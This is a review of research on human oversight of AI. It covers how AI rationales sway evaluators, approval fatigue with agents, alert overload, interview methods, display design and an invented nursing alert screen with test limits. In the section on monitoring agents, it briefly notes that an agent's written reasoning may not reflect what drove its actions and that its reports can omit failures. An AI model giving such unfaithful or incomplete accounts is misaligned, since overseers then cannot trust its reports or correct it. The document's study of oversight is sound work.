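Expertise made little difference overall, except when the AI recommended passing an entry. In those cases, the rationale raised the pass rate by about 16 percentage points among non-experts and 3 among experts. In the trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) calls all 228 evaluators experienced, but Lane and colleagues count 156 of them as non-experts, including 113 undergraduates.

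Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks, and concluded that people who engaged more with an entry were more likely to override the AI's objective rejections, especially if they had a rationale. Their coefficients don't clearly support this. Without AI, each unit of clicking (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a change of −0.394 in the measure of passing an entry. Rationales added 0.285, making the change −0.109. So people with rationales who clicked more were still slightly less likely to pass the entry, and therefore to override the AI. Clicks are also a doubtful measure of scrutiny, because evaluators who rejected an entry had to select a reason as well.

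### Did the rationales make decisions worse?

People overrode 40% of the AI's rejections when they saw only its recommendation, and 35% when they also saw a rationale. Whether the lower rate made decisions worse depends on how many of the additional entries that stayed rejected deserved to go forward.

The 2025 paper tested this by having separate judges rate the entries. If evaluators choose well, the entries they pass should get higher ratings than the ones they reject. For innovativeness, the gap was 0.15 points without AI, 0.37 with bare recommendations and 0.31 with rationales. The gap was also larger with bare recommendations than with rationales for expected impact and fit with the competition's theme, but slightly smaller for feasibility. These differences between the two kinds of AI help were small compared with their margins of error. A conference version, *Narrative AI and the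 Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both kinds of help were better than no AI and that rationales brought no further improvement.

A newer analysis is less favorable to rationales. In the abstract for a November 2026 seminar at TECHNIS, an innovation research group, the team compares the evaluators' decisions with those of independent experts. By that standard, bare recommendations improved decisions but rationales did not. Evaluators who saw rationales rejected substantially more entries that the experts would have passed, and made fewer "productive overrides", in which an evaluator correctly goes against the AI. The team attributes this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking the entry themselves.

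In all three versions, rationales increased compliance, but decisions were no better than with a recommendation alone. Whether rationales also cancelled the benefit of the recommendation depends on which experts set the standard. This is a problem when the disputed criterion is whether an entry is good enough, because experts disagree about that too.

The AI's strictness also affected the result. The researchers told GPT-4 to reject any entry that did not clearly meet a criterion, and they counted any probability below 75% as a rejection. GPT-4 passed 42% of the entries, while evaluators without AI passed 68%. Persuasive reasons from a strict AI will mainly lead people to reject good entries, while persuasive reasons from a lenient one might lead them to accept weak entries. A push towards rejection could be useful in some jobs. The team suggests fraud detection as an example, according to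 *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone.

### Length, citations and consistency

People who don't check the substance of a rationale may judge it by features that are easier to see, such as length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions and explanations of different lengths. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations increased this overestimation.

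UC Irvine (2025), the lead researcher's university, describes two problems. The calibration gap is the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. An overseer mainly needs to close the discrimination gap. If a warning lowered her confidence in every answer by 15 points, her average confidence might become accurate, but she would be no better at choosing which answers to reject.

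Steyvers and colleagues narrowed both gaps by rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that uncertain answers sounded uncertain. As with the confidence figures in the loan experiment, this helps only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right.

A bare probability might serve the same purpose as careful wording. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues. People caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw the model's estimate of the probability that it was right. The first version of their paper presented fluent explanations as a trap. The August 2026 revision kept the figures but reported no significant difference in error-catching across the four kinds of help (*p* = 0.055), and concluded that no single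 kind works best for every task. The difference is large enough to justify a bigger experiment, but it is weak evidence for removing explanations.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. A link to the applicant's payslip makes it much easier for a loan officer to check the income figure, but if she doesn't open it, the link may just make her more confident.

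People also respond to consistency. In the MIT Solve experiment, evaluators followed the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and agreed with one another across the five criteria. This agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among five independent reviewers, because the same model had read the same application five times and one misunderstanding could have affected several of its reasons. Contradictions are more useful to an overseer, because if two reasons contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

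### What the overseer of an agent has to follow

When the AI acts as an agent, the overseer has to judge a series of steps instead of one output. In an invented example, a bank's agent handles a loan application from start to finish. It reads the payslips, looks up the applicant's debts, calculates the debt payments as a share of income, applies the bank's policy, writes a refusal letter and asks the loan officer for permission to send it. If the agent misreads the income in the first step, the letter will be wrong even if it does every later step correctly. The letter the loan officer is asked to approve will still follow from the figures above it, because the agent made the mistake five steps earlier.

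Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 40% of 50-step tasks, assuming the mistakes are independent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395).

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes three ways to oversee an agent. Before the work starts, users can steer the agent by setting its task, constraints and permissions. While it runs, they can monitor it for serious failures. Afterwards, they can audit what it did. Data & Society considers all three necessary but limited. For example, the loan officer can forbid her agent to send letters without permission, but she can't list in advance every way it might misread a payslip, and an audit next month comes too late for an applicant who has already received a refusal.

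Monitoring an agent is hard because it produces material faster than people can review it. Mitchell and colleagues list what a conscientious overseer would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it selects, the instructions it passes to them, its exchanges with other components and its outputs. The record may also be wrong, since an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports can leave out failures. When several agents work together, one may fail to pass on information that another needs without either agent's record looking faulty on its own.

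*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Its main argument is about situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around her and what it implies. A person keeps up with a task while doing it herself, but if she only watches an agent do it, she gradually loses track, even though she has to be ready to step in at the critical moment. Over months she may also lose the skills she would need to take over. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to handle a system's failures as the system becomes more capable.

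Some of the supporting evidence comes from software development. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers relied on shortcuts when supervising coding agents. For example, they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time and will often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the mistake.

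### Permission requests

Many agents stop and ask before they take certain actions, which seems to turn a long task back into a series of single decisions. But Mitchell and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The user of an agent is often overseeing it while trying to get her own task finished, and each request delays that task.

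Three things have to go right before a permission request catches an error:

share of errors caught = *a* × *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the share of errors that lead to a request, *b* is the share of requests the overseer really examines, and *c* is the chance that an examined request shows her enough to recognise the error. These invented figures compare three designs:

| | Few requests | Many requests | Few requests with evidence |
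|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per task | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Errors that lead to a request (*a*) | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Requests examined (*b*) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of recognising the error (*c*) | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 12% | about 5% | 24% |

With many requests, the overseer examines eight per task instead of four and still catches less than half as many errors. A better explanation can improve only *c*. For the refusal letter, it might show the income figure beside the payslip, along with the steps that depended on that figure.

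The figures treat all errors as equally serious, but a real agent should ask first about actions that are hard or impossible to undo. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at well-chosen points, displays that help people regain awareness of the situation, and workplace measures such as rotating staff before their attention fades. They also warn that developers may use people's responses to train later models, so if overseers approve bad actions out of habit, the next version of the agent could learn that those actions were acceptable.

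### Alerts on a submarine

Security teams have faced a similar overload for years. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an industry survey in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false alarms. AI systems now investigate alerts and write out their reasoning for a person to review, which gives people more to read.

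Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician who operates the combat system and, in their proposed set-up, also watches a network of nearly a thousand devices. A sign of a real intrusion appears in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software. Some alerts concern faults that the crew can't fix at sea, and others never clear because they come from the way the system was installed. The technician learns which kinds of alert are almost always harmless and closes them unread. This is sensible given his experience, but he will probably miss a real attack that looks like one of them.

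The usual remedy is to send people only the cases that look riskiest or in which the AI is least confident. Conklin and colleagues object that this treats the reviewer's capacity as constant. They propose estimating it from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it has changed course. The system would then choose how closely the technician should review each piece of AI reasoning:

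- log it without human review;
- check the single riskiest step;
- read the whole chain of reasoning;
- send it to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

The proposed system would estimate the risk of attack separately from his workload. An attack might come while he is busy, so it would be dangerous to show him less whenever his workload rose. During a routine communications window, he has time to spare and the network is exposed, so he would see more alerts. While the submarine evades a torpedo with its outside connections closed, he would see fewer low-value alerts. If he is busy and the network is exposed, important alerts would still interrupt him.

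Nobody has yet shown that this works. Conklin and colleagues call the link between such data and the quality of human review a hypothesis, and say the rules need calibrating against how people perform. They also acknowledge that if the system handles more cases by itself when the technician is busy, he could get used to approving the rest without thinking. To counter this, the system would keep every hidden case for later audit and sometimes make him review cases it could have handled alone.

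### Which findings carry over to agents?

The persuasive effect of written rationales probably carries over to agents, because their plans and progress reports are also fluent text from a language model. The effect could be even stronger, since an evaluator at MIT Solve had the application in front of her, while someone reading an agent's summary may have no other convenient account of what happened.

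Making an AI's work easy to check should also help people oversee individual actions. A coding agent can show a file before and after a change, much as the highlighted maze route let people see a wrong turn. It is less clear that this helps with errors spread over several steps. Doctors had the same difficulty when they could verify single lesions but not how the AI had combined them into a cancer stage. Conklin and colleagues mention a long-term study in a working security centre, where analysts used language models to make sense of a case but not to reach the final decision. The study recommended showing analysts evidence instead of recommendations, which fits the earlier results on process-oriented support.

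The cognitive forcing experiment closest to overseeing an agent is the one in which questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance. A loan officer could answer similar questions before the agent starts, such as whether the payslips cover a typical month. But a letter the agent has sent can't be taken back the way a writer can discard a bad draft. Asking overseers for their own answer first is harder to apply to agents, because planning a 50-step task alone would remove most of the reason for using one. Overseers could still give their own answer first for a few consequential steps.

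Regular hints during the flight helped the pilots prepare before they had to decide, and regular updates might likewise help an agent's overseer stay aware of the situation. However, the pilots were flying the aircraft and had every reason to follow events. People usually delegate a task to an agent so that they can think about something else. People's growing complacency over 50 similar decisions is therefore a more worrying precedent, particularly for permission requests that are nearly always harmless.

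The numbers from single-decision experiments should not be applied to agents. An overreliance rate is a share of wrong outputs, and with an agent it isn't obvious what counts as one output. If the misread income leads to five further steps, an experimenter could count one error or six. Counting the harmful outcomes prevented would avoid this problem and is closer to the purpose of oversight.

Such a test could adapt the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026), in which 196 students each received eight AI suggestions about their own proposals, four sound and four flawed. Some could accept or reject all the suggestions at once, some decided on each one separately, and some also had to write a brief reason for each decision. With an agent, the eight suggestions would become actions in a single task, and some of the flawed ones would look reasonable unless the overseer remembered an earlier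 step. If writing reasons helped overseers catch the obvious flaws but not the ones that depended on an earlier step, their main problem would be losing track of the task, and making them think harder about each action would not solve it.

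## How can an oversight interface be designed and tested around real decisions?

Most of the experiments so far started with a type of explanation and measured its effects. Designers can also start with a decision that overseers find hard and ask what would help. They study past incidents, list the hard decisions along with the cues and common errors in each, choose what to show for each one, and test the interface with an AI that is sometimes wrong.

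### Interviews about hard cases

The critical decision method is an interview about a real incident that tested an expert's skill. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor described it in 1989, building on the fireground study. The expert first chooses a case in which her decision mattered and a less experienced person might have gone wrong. She and the interviewer then rebuild the timeline and go through it decision by decision. Finally, the interviewer changes a fact and asks whether she would have acted differently.

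The most useful incidents for AI oversight are those in which the AI made a mistake that people caught late or missed. A loan officer who nearly approved a loan because the AI had misread a payslip may be able to say what made her look again.

Researchers also used this method with the neonatal nurses mentioned earlier. Some of the cues these nurses used to spot infection were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a warning screen copied from an adult ward would have highlighted the wrong signs.

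### What controllers look for

*Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control* (Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues, 2022) reports similar interviews with 13 Swedish air traffic controllers, who had an average of 17 years' experience. Each controller resolved a conflict in a simulator, then watched a recording that showed where they had been looking and explained what they had been doing, rather than describing an incident from memory.

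Two aircraft were due to cross at the same altitude, while two others flew 1,000 feet above and below them, which made it harder to solve the conflict with a climb or descent. The researchers identified 16 decision cues and sorted them by the step in which controllers used them. The last column of this table adds what a designer might conclude.

| Step | Cues mentioned most often | What a display could do |
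|---|---|---|
| Detecting the conflict | Altitude (12 of 13 controllers) | Keep altitude visible beside every aircraft |
| Working out a solution | Predicted closest distance (12), route (7), where an aircraft will begin its descent (7) | Bring these together when the controller selects the pair |
| Monitoring the solution | Predicted closest distance (9) | Keep it on screen until the aircraft have passed |

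The software already calculated the closest distance, but controllers worked out the start of the descent in their heads, so a display could calculate that for them. Four controllers also considered the wind. Some would leave a conflict alone in light traffic if they expected the wind to widen the gap between the aircraft enough. An AI that ignored wind would recommend a turn these controllers thought unnecessary, and an explanation based on speed and heading would not show them why.

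Meyer and colleagues conclude that working out a solution is the most demanding step because it involved the most cues. The number of cues is only a rough guide to difficulty, since one ambiguous cue can be harder to use than five clear ones. Controllers also differed a lot in the cues they mentioned. Hardly any mentioned speed, perhaps because it mattered little in this scenario, so it would be a mistake to leave speed off the screen on this evidence. The recordings reduced reliance on memory, but an easy training conflict can't show what experts do in the hard cases the critical decision method looks for.

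### A decision aid for ship crews

After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Navy funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Klein's group interviewed naval officers about real incidents and found that the officers struggled mostly with working out what an approaching aircraft was doing. Once they knew, they usually recognised what to do.

The programme's designers therefore built a prototype decision aid that concentrated on understanding the situation. Its displays supported different parts of the recognition-primed decision model:

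- **Recognising the situation**: a graph showed the path of a selected aircraft over time, including its altitude, and the range of the weapons involved. An officer could see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending without comparing successive numbers. Some of the Vincennes crew had believed that the airliner was descending when it was climbing.
- **Explaining an unclear situation**: a panel listed the evidence for a threat assessment, the evidence against it, and the assumptions needed to maintain it. This was meant to help officers build a story that accounted for the facts and notice when it no longer did.
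- **Acting in time**: a timeline showed the planned responses and when each was due.

In the 1990s, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested the aid with eight expert Navy teams in simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. With the aid, teams identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early on, took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats, and spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation.

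This is unusually good evidence, because the people tested were experts doing a realistic version of their job. But there were only eight teams, and the study compared the whole aid with no aid, so it can't show which display helped. The main results also provide little information about what crews did when the aid's own threat assessment was wrong. After the Vincennes incident, it is as important for a crew to hold fire against a harmless aircraft as to act against a dangerous one, and a count of defensive actions measures only the second.

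### Showing which actions are safe

Ecological interface design starts from the limits that a situation places on action, such as the laws of physics, and makes them visible. These limits apply even to problems nobody has faced, whereas interviews can reveal only problems that experts have faced. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection and Resolution*, Borst, Visser and colleagues explain the approach through the solution space diagram, a type of display also used in the controller experiments described earlier.

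The diagram is a ring around one aircraft. Direction from the centre shows heading and distance from the centre shows speed, so the inner and outer edges of the ring mark the aircraft's minimum and maximum speeds. An arrow shows its current heading and speed. Each nearby aircraft adds a triangle covering the combinations of heading and speed that would bring the two too close together. If the tip of the arrow is inside a triangle, the controller has to move it to any part of the ring outside the triangles.

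The triangle's width depends on how far apart the aircraft are:

half-angle of the triangle = arcsin(required separation ÷ current distance)

Suppose two aircraft fly at the same speed on paths that cross at a right angle, each 20 nautical miles from the crossing point, and must stay 5 miles apart. They are 28.3 miles from each other, so the half-angle of the triangle on the diagram is about 10°, and one of them has to turn about 20° in either direction to get clear. If the controller waits until each is 10 miles from the crossing, the turn has to be about 41°. On the diagram, she would see the triangle widen and the safe space shrink. If a third aircraft's triangle covered the left turn, the diagram would show that only the right turn was open.

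The same diagram could make an AI's advice easy to check. If the AI proposes a heading, the controller can see whether it falls inside a triangle, much as people in the maze experiments could see whether a route went through a wall. However, the diagram would not help if it used the same wrong position data as the AI.

Borst and colleagues tested the diagram as a training aid. Sixteen engineering students learned standard solutions to five kinds of conflict over two days, and half of the students used the diagram. Everyone then took the final test on an ordinary radar screen. After excluding one outlier from each group, the researchers found no significant overall difference between the groups.

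In one conflict, a third aircraft made the standard solution unsafe. Three of the seven students who had trained without the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven who had trained with it. The difference could easily be chance, and the diagram group seemed worse at recognising another conflict. The diagram group also tended to send aircraft back to their routes too early and then had to correct them. In training, these students had learned to steer just outside the diagram's triangles, and they kept doing so when the triangles were no longer visible. The experiment tested what students retained without the diagram, so it doesn't show whether controllers who have it catch more AI errors.

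### What overseers ask for

Overseers themselves can also provide design ideas. In a 2025 study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, researchers asked 12 people with marking experience to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves, but later decided that this was inefficient and frustrating. In a second session, they designed paper versions of a better interface.

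The researchers identified four needs that overseers have: understanding their role, understanding the AI's abilities and how it reaches decisions, contributing something meaningful, and having contact with other overseers and with the AI. They combined these needs with SMART, a psychological model of what makes work satisfying, to produce 12 design considerations.

| Kind of work | Considerations | An idea from the workshops |
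|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningful oversight | A separate area for students close to failing |
| Allows mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding the role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Saving an answer to review later |
| Social | Relationship to other overseers, to the people affected and to the AI | A "Board of Shame" for odd answers |
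| Tolerable | Avoiding overload; avoiding conflicting roles | Asking the AI to grade again instead of correcting the grade |

Two groups left out the button for accepting a grade because it tempted them to judge every answer. Leaving it out may help overseers concentrate on doubtful cases, but it also makes unread answers look the same in the records as checked ones, so the university couldn't tell how much oversight had taken place.

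These ideas are based on what 12 people said they wanted and on general research into job satisfaction. Nobody measured whether the proposed screens helped people catch wrong grades, and the researchers say the effects still need testing. The experiments with meal photographs showed that people may prefer the less useful explanation, so their wishes are better evidence of what motivates them than of what helps them catch errors. Motivation still matters, because an overseer who finds the work pointless is unlikely to keep doing it well.

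The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues is broader. It separates three layers of oversight: correcting single outputs as they appear, watching for patterns that call for retraining or redesign, and enforcing legal and contractual duties. It also gives conditions for monitoring and intervention, which a designer can turn into questions about any error that got through:

- **Availability**: did the relevant information reach the overseer in time?
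- **Detection**: did she notice it?
- **Interpretation**: did she understand what it meant?
- **Capability**: did she have the skill, authority and willingness to act?
- **Feasibility**: was there an action that could still work?

The framework came out of discussions at a research seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried it on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that responsibility could end up with neither of the two overseers. So the framework can expose gaps in a plan, but no outcome data show that organisations using it prevent more harm.

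### Nurses and a misleading score

An experiment with nurses shows why a design needs testing with a bad AI as well as a good one. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. The display always showed vital signs, laboratory results and basic facts about the patient. Depending on the experimental condition, it also showed an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes marking the relevant data, both, or neither.

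Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not. Participants did 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, and the notes alone had a similar but weaker effect.

The notes, a kind of explanation, sometimes pointed away from the AI's conclusion. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says it "swept everything else away". The experiment didn't compare the bar with a less prominent display, so its colour and size are only a possible cause of this effect.

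Morey and colleagues found that participants got some cases wrong when the AI's prediction was wrong, even though they handled those cases easily without AI. Participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and the researchers don't attribute this to lack of effort. Most participants were students, so the effect might be larger or smaller among experienced nurses.

The researchers call their method Joint Activity Testing. They choose cases on which the AI performs well, moderately well and badly, have people work on them with and without the AI, and report the results separately. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists the two minimum requirements: testing people and AI together, and covering the full range of AI performance.

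An average could have hidden the harm from misleading predictions, as in the earlier example of the beginner and the expert. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than testing an AI alone. They are developing software for it, so they have an interest in its success, but the case for reporting results separately doesn't depend on their method.

### A screen for deterioration alerts

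The following invented design is for a nurse who looks after surgical patients at night. An AI estimates each patient's risk of needing emergency care in the next 12 hours. One patient's blood pressure is normal, but over six hours her heart rate has climbed from 78 to 104 and her breathing rate from 14 to 21. The AI puts her risk at 3%, but she is becoming seriously ill.

Interviews about past cases might produce a list like this:

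| Hard decision | Useful cues | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient to check next | Slow changes; time since the last check | Going to the loudest alarm |
| Whether a change is real | Several signs changing together; recent drugs or activity; loose sensors | Putting a slow rise down to pain |
| Whether to call for help | Speed of change; response to treatment | Waiting for one more reading |

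The screen follows the order of these decisions. As in process-oriented support, the AI's conclusion comes late.

| When | What the nurse sees |
|---|---|
| At all times | Alarms for dangerous readings, which a low AI score can't silence |
| In the patient list | Time since each patient's last check, and arrows for signs that are changing, but no AI scores |
| On opening a patient's record | Graphs of the past 12 hours with the latest exact values, the patient's usual range, recent drugs and missing readings |
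| After rating her concern from 0 to 10 | The AI's score, no larger or brighter than the other figures, and how many past patients with that score had an emergency |
| If her rating and the score differ widely | The readings that support each view, and a prompt to repeat a doubtful measurement |
| On request | The weight of each input, older laboratory results, notes and earlier scores |

The list is not sorted by AI score, because that would show the nurse the AI's assessment before she had made her own. Graphs help her see changes, and exact values let her check a suspicious reading. She rates her concern first because cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance in several experiments, though not in all. If the rating added 14 seconds to each check, as answering first did in the alien experiment, 60 checks in a night would take 14 minutes longer.

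When the nurse and the AI disagree about a patient's risk, the higher of the two ratings determines how soon someone checks the patient again, so an AI score of 3% can't cancel the nurse's concern. This rule is untested and will cause extra checks. In *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, nurses describe false alarms and the tiring work of verifying AI output. The hospital would have to decide how large a disagreement triggers a check, and might drop the rule if nurses began to enter low ratings to avoid the checks.

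The AI also has to alert the nurse immediately if its score rises sharply, even when nobody has opened the patient's record. The alert names the change, such as "breathing rate up by 7 in six hours". This shows her the AI's assessment before she has rated her own concern, but delaying the response to a possible emergency to keep her rating independent would be worse.

Designers also need to know what the score is based on. CONCERN, a warning system described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, calculates hourly risk scores partly from how often and when nurses assess a patient. The system makes nurses' worries visible to the rest of the team, and researchers have tested it in a randomised trial. But because the score depends partly on nurses' assessments, it is not an independent second opinion. If a low score led a nurse to check a patient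 less often, fewer checks could help keep the score low.

### What would count as failure

A test could use 24 past patients whose outcomes are known, 12 with an emergency and 12 without. In each group of 12, the AI's score would be accurate for four patients, middling for four and misleading for four. Each nurse would see each patient once, either with no AI, with the score shown immediately, or with the new screen. The display used for a given patient would vary from nurse to nurse. The nurses would work under time pressure, with interruptions. Because so many misleading scores could make them suspicious, the test should begin with a run of accurate ones, as the mammogram experiment did.

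The hospital should set its limits before seeing any results. The new screen fails if any of these happens:

- when the score is misleadingly low, nurses recognise emergencies over 5 percentage points less often than without AI;
- when the score is misleadingly high, they call the emergency team to stable patients over 10 points more often than without AI;
- when the score is accurate, they call for help more than a minute later than nurses who see the score immediately.

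These invented results show the share of emergencies that nurses recognise. The average assumes that in normal use 85% of scores are accurate, 10% middling and 5% misleading.

| AI's score | No AI | Score shown immediately | New screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 95% | 93% |
| Middling | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Misleading | 80% | 40% | 74% |
| Average in normal use | 80% | 91% | 91% |

The two AI displays have the same average, but the new screen is much safer when the AI's output is misleading. It still fails the test because its 74% is 6 points below what nurses score without AI.

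A small test couldn't establish this. With 90 nurses, a test would collect about 120 decisions per display on emergencies with misleading scores, and the difference between two displays would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Cutting that margin to 5 points would take roughly 370 nurses, or more if some nurses are consistently better than others. The Ohio State study had 462 participants, but most such tests are far smaller.

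The questions from Gaube and colleagues can help explain the failures, and the nurses' first ratings would help answer some of them. If a nurse rated her concern as 8 and lowered it to 3 after seeing the score, she had noticed the danger but the score led her to dismiss it. The designers might then remove the score for patients she is already worried about. If her first rating was 2, she had missed or misread the rising heart rate, and the graphs need to be clearer. If she stayed worried but didn't call, she may have lacked the authority or feared a reprimand, which no change to the screen would fix. Langer and colleagues report proposals to also measure overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental effort, which could help distinguish these causes.

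The designers should test a revised screen on new patients, because a change made to fix four known cases may not help with others. Morey and colleagues warn that such patches can also create new weaknesses. A screen that passes would then need a trial on a working ward, where nurses have to leave the screen to care for patients. Such trials are rare for newer systems. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI that acts with some independence, found that only two of 13 reports had evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.
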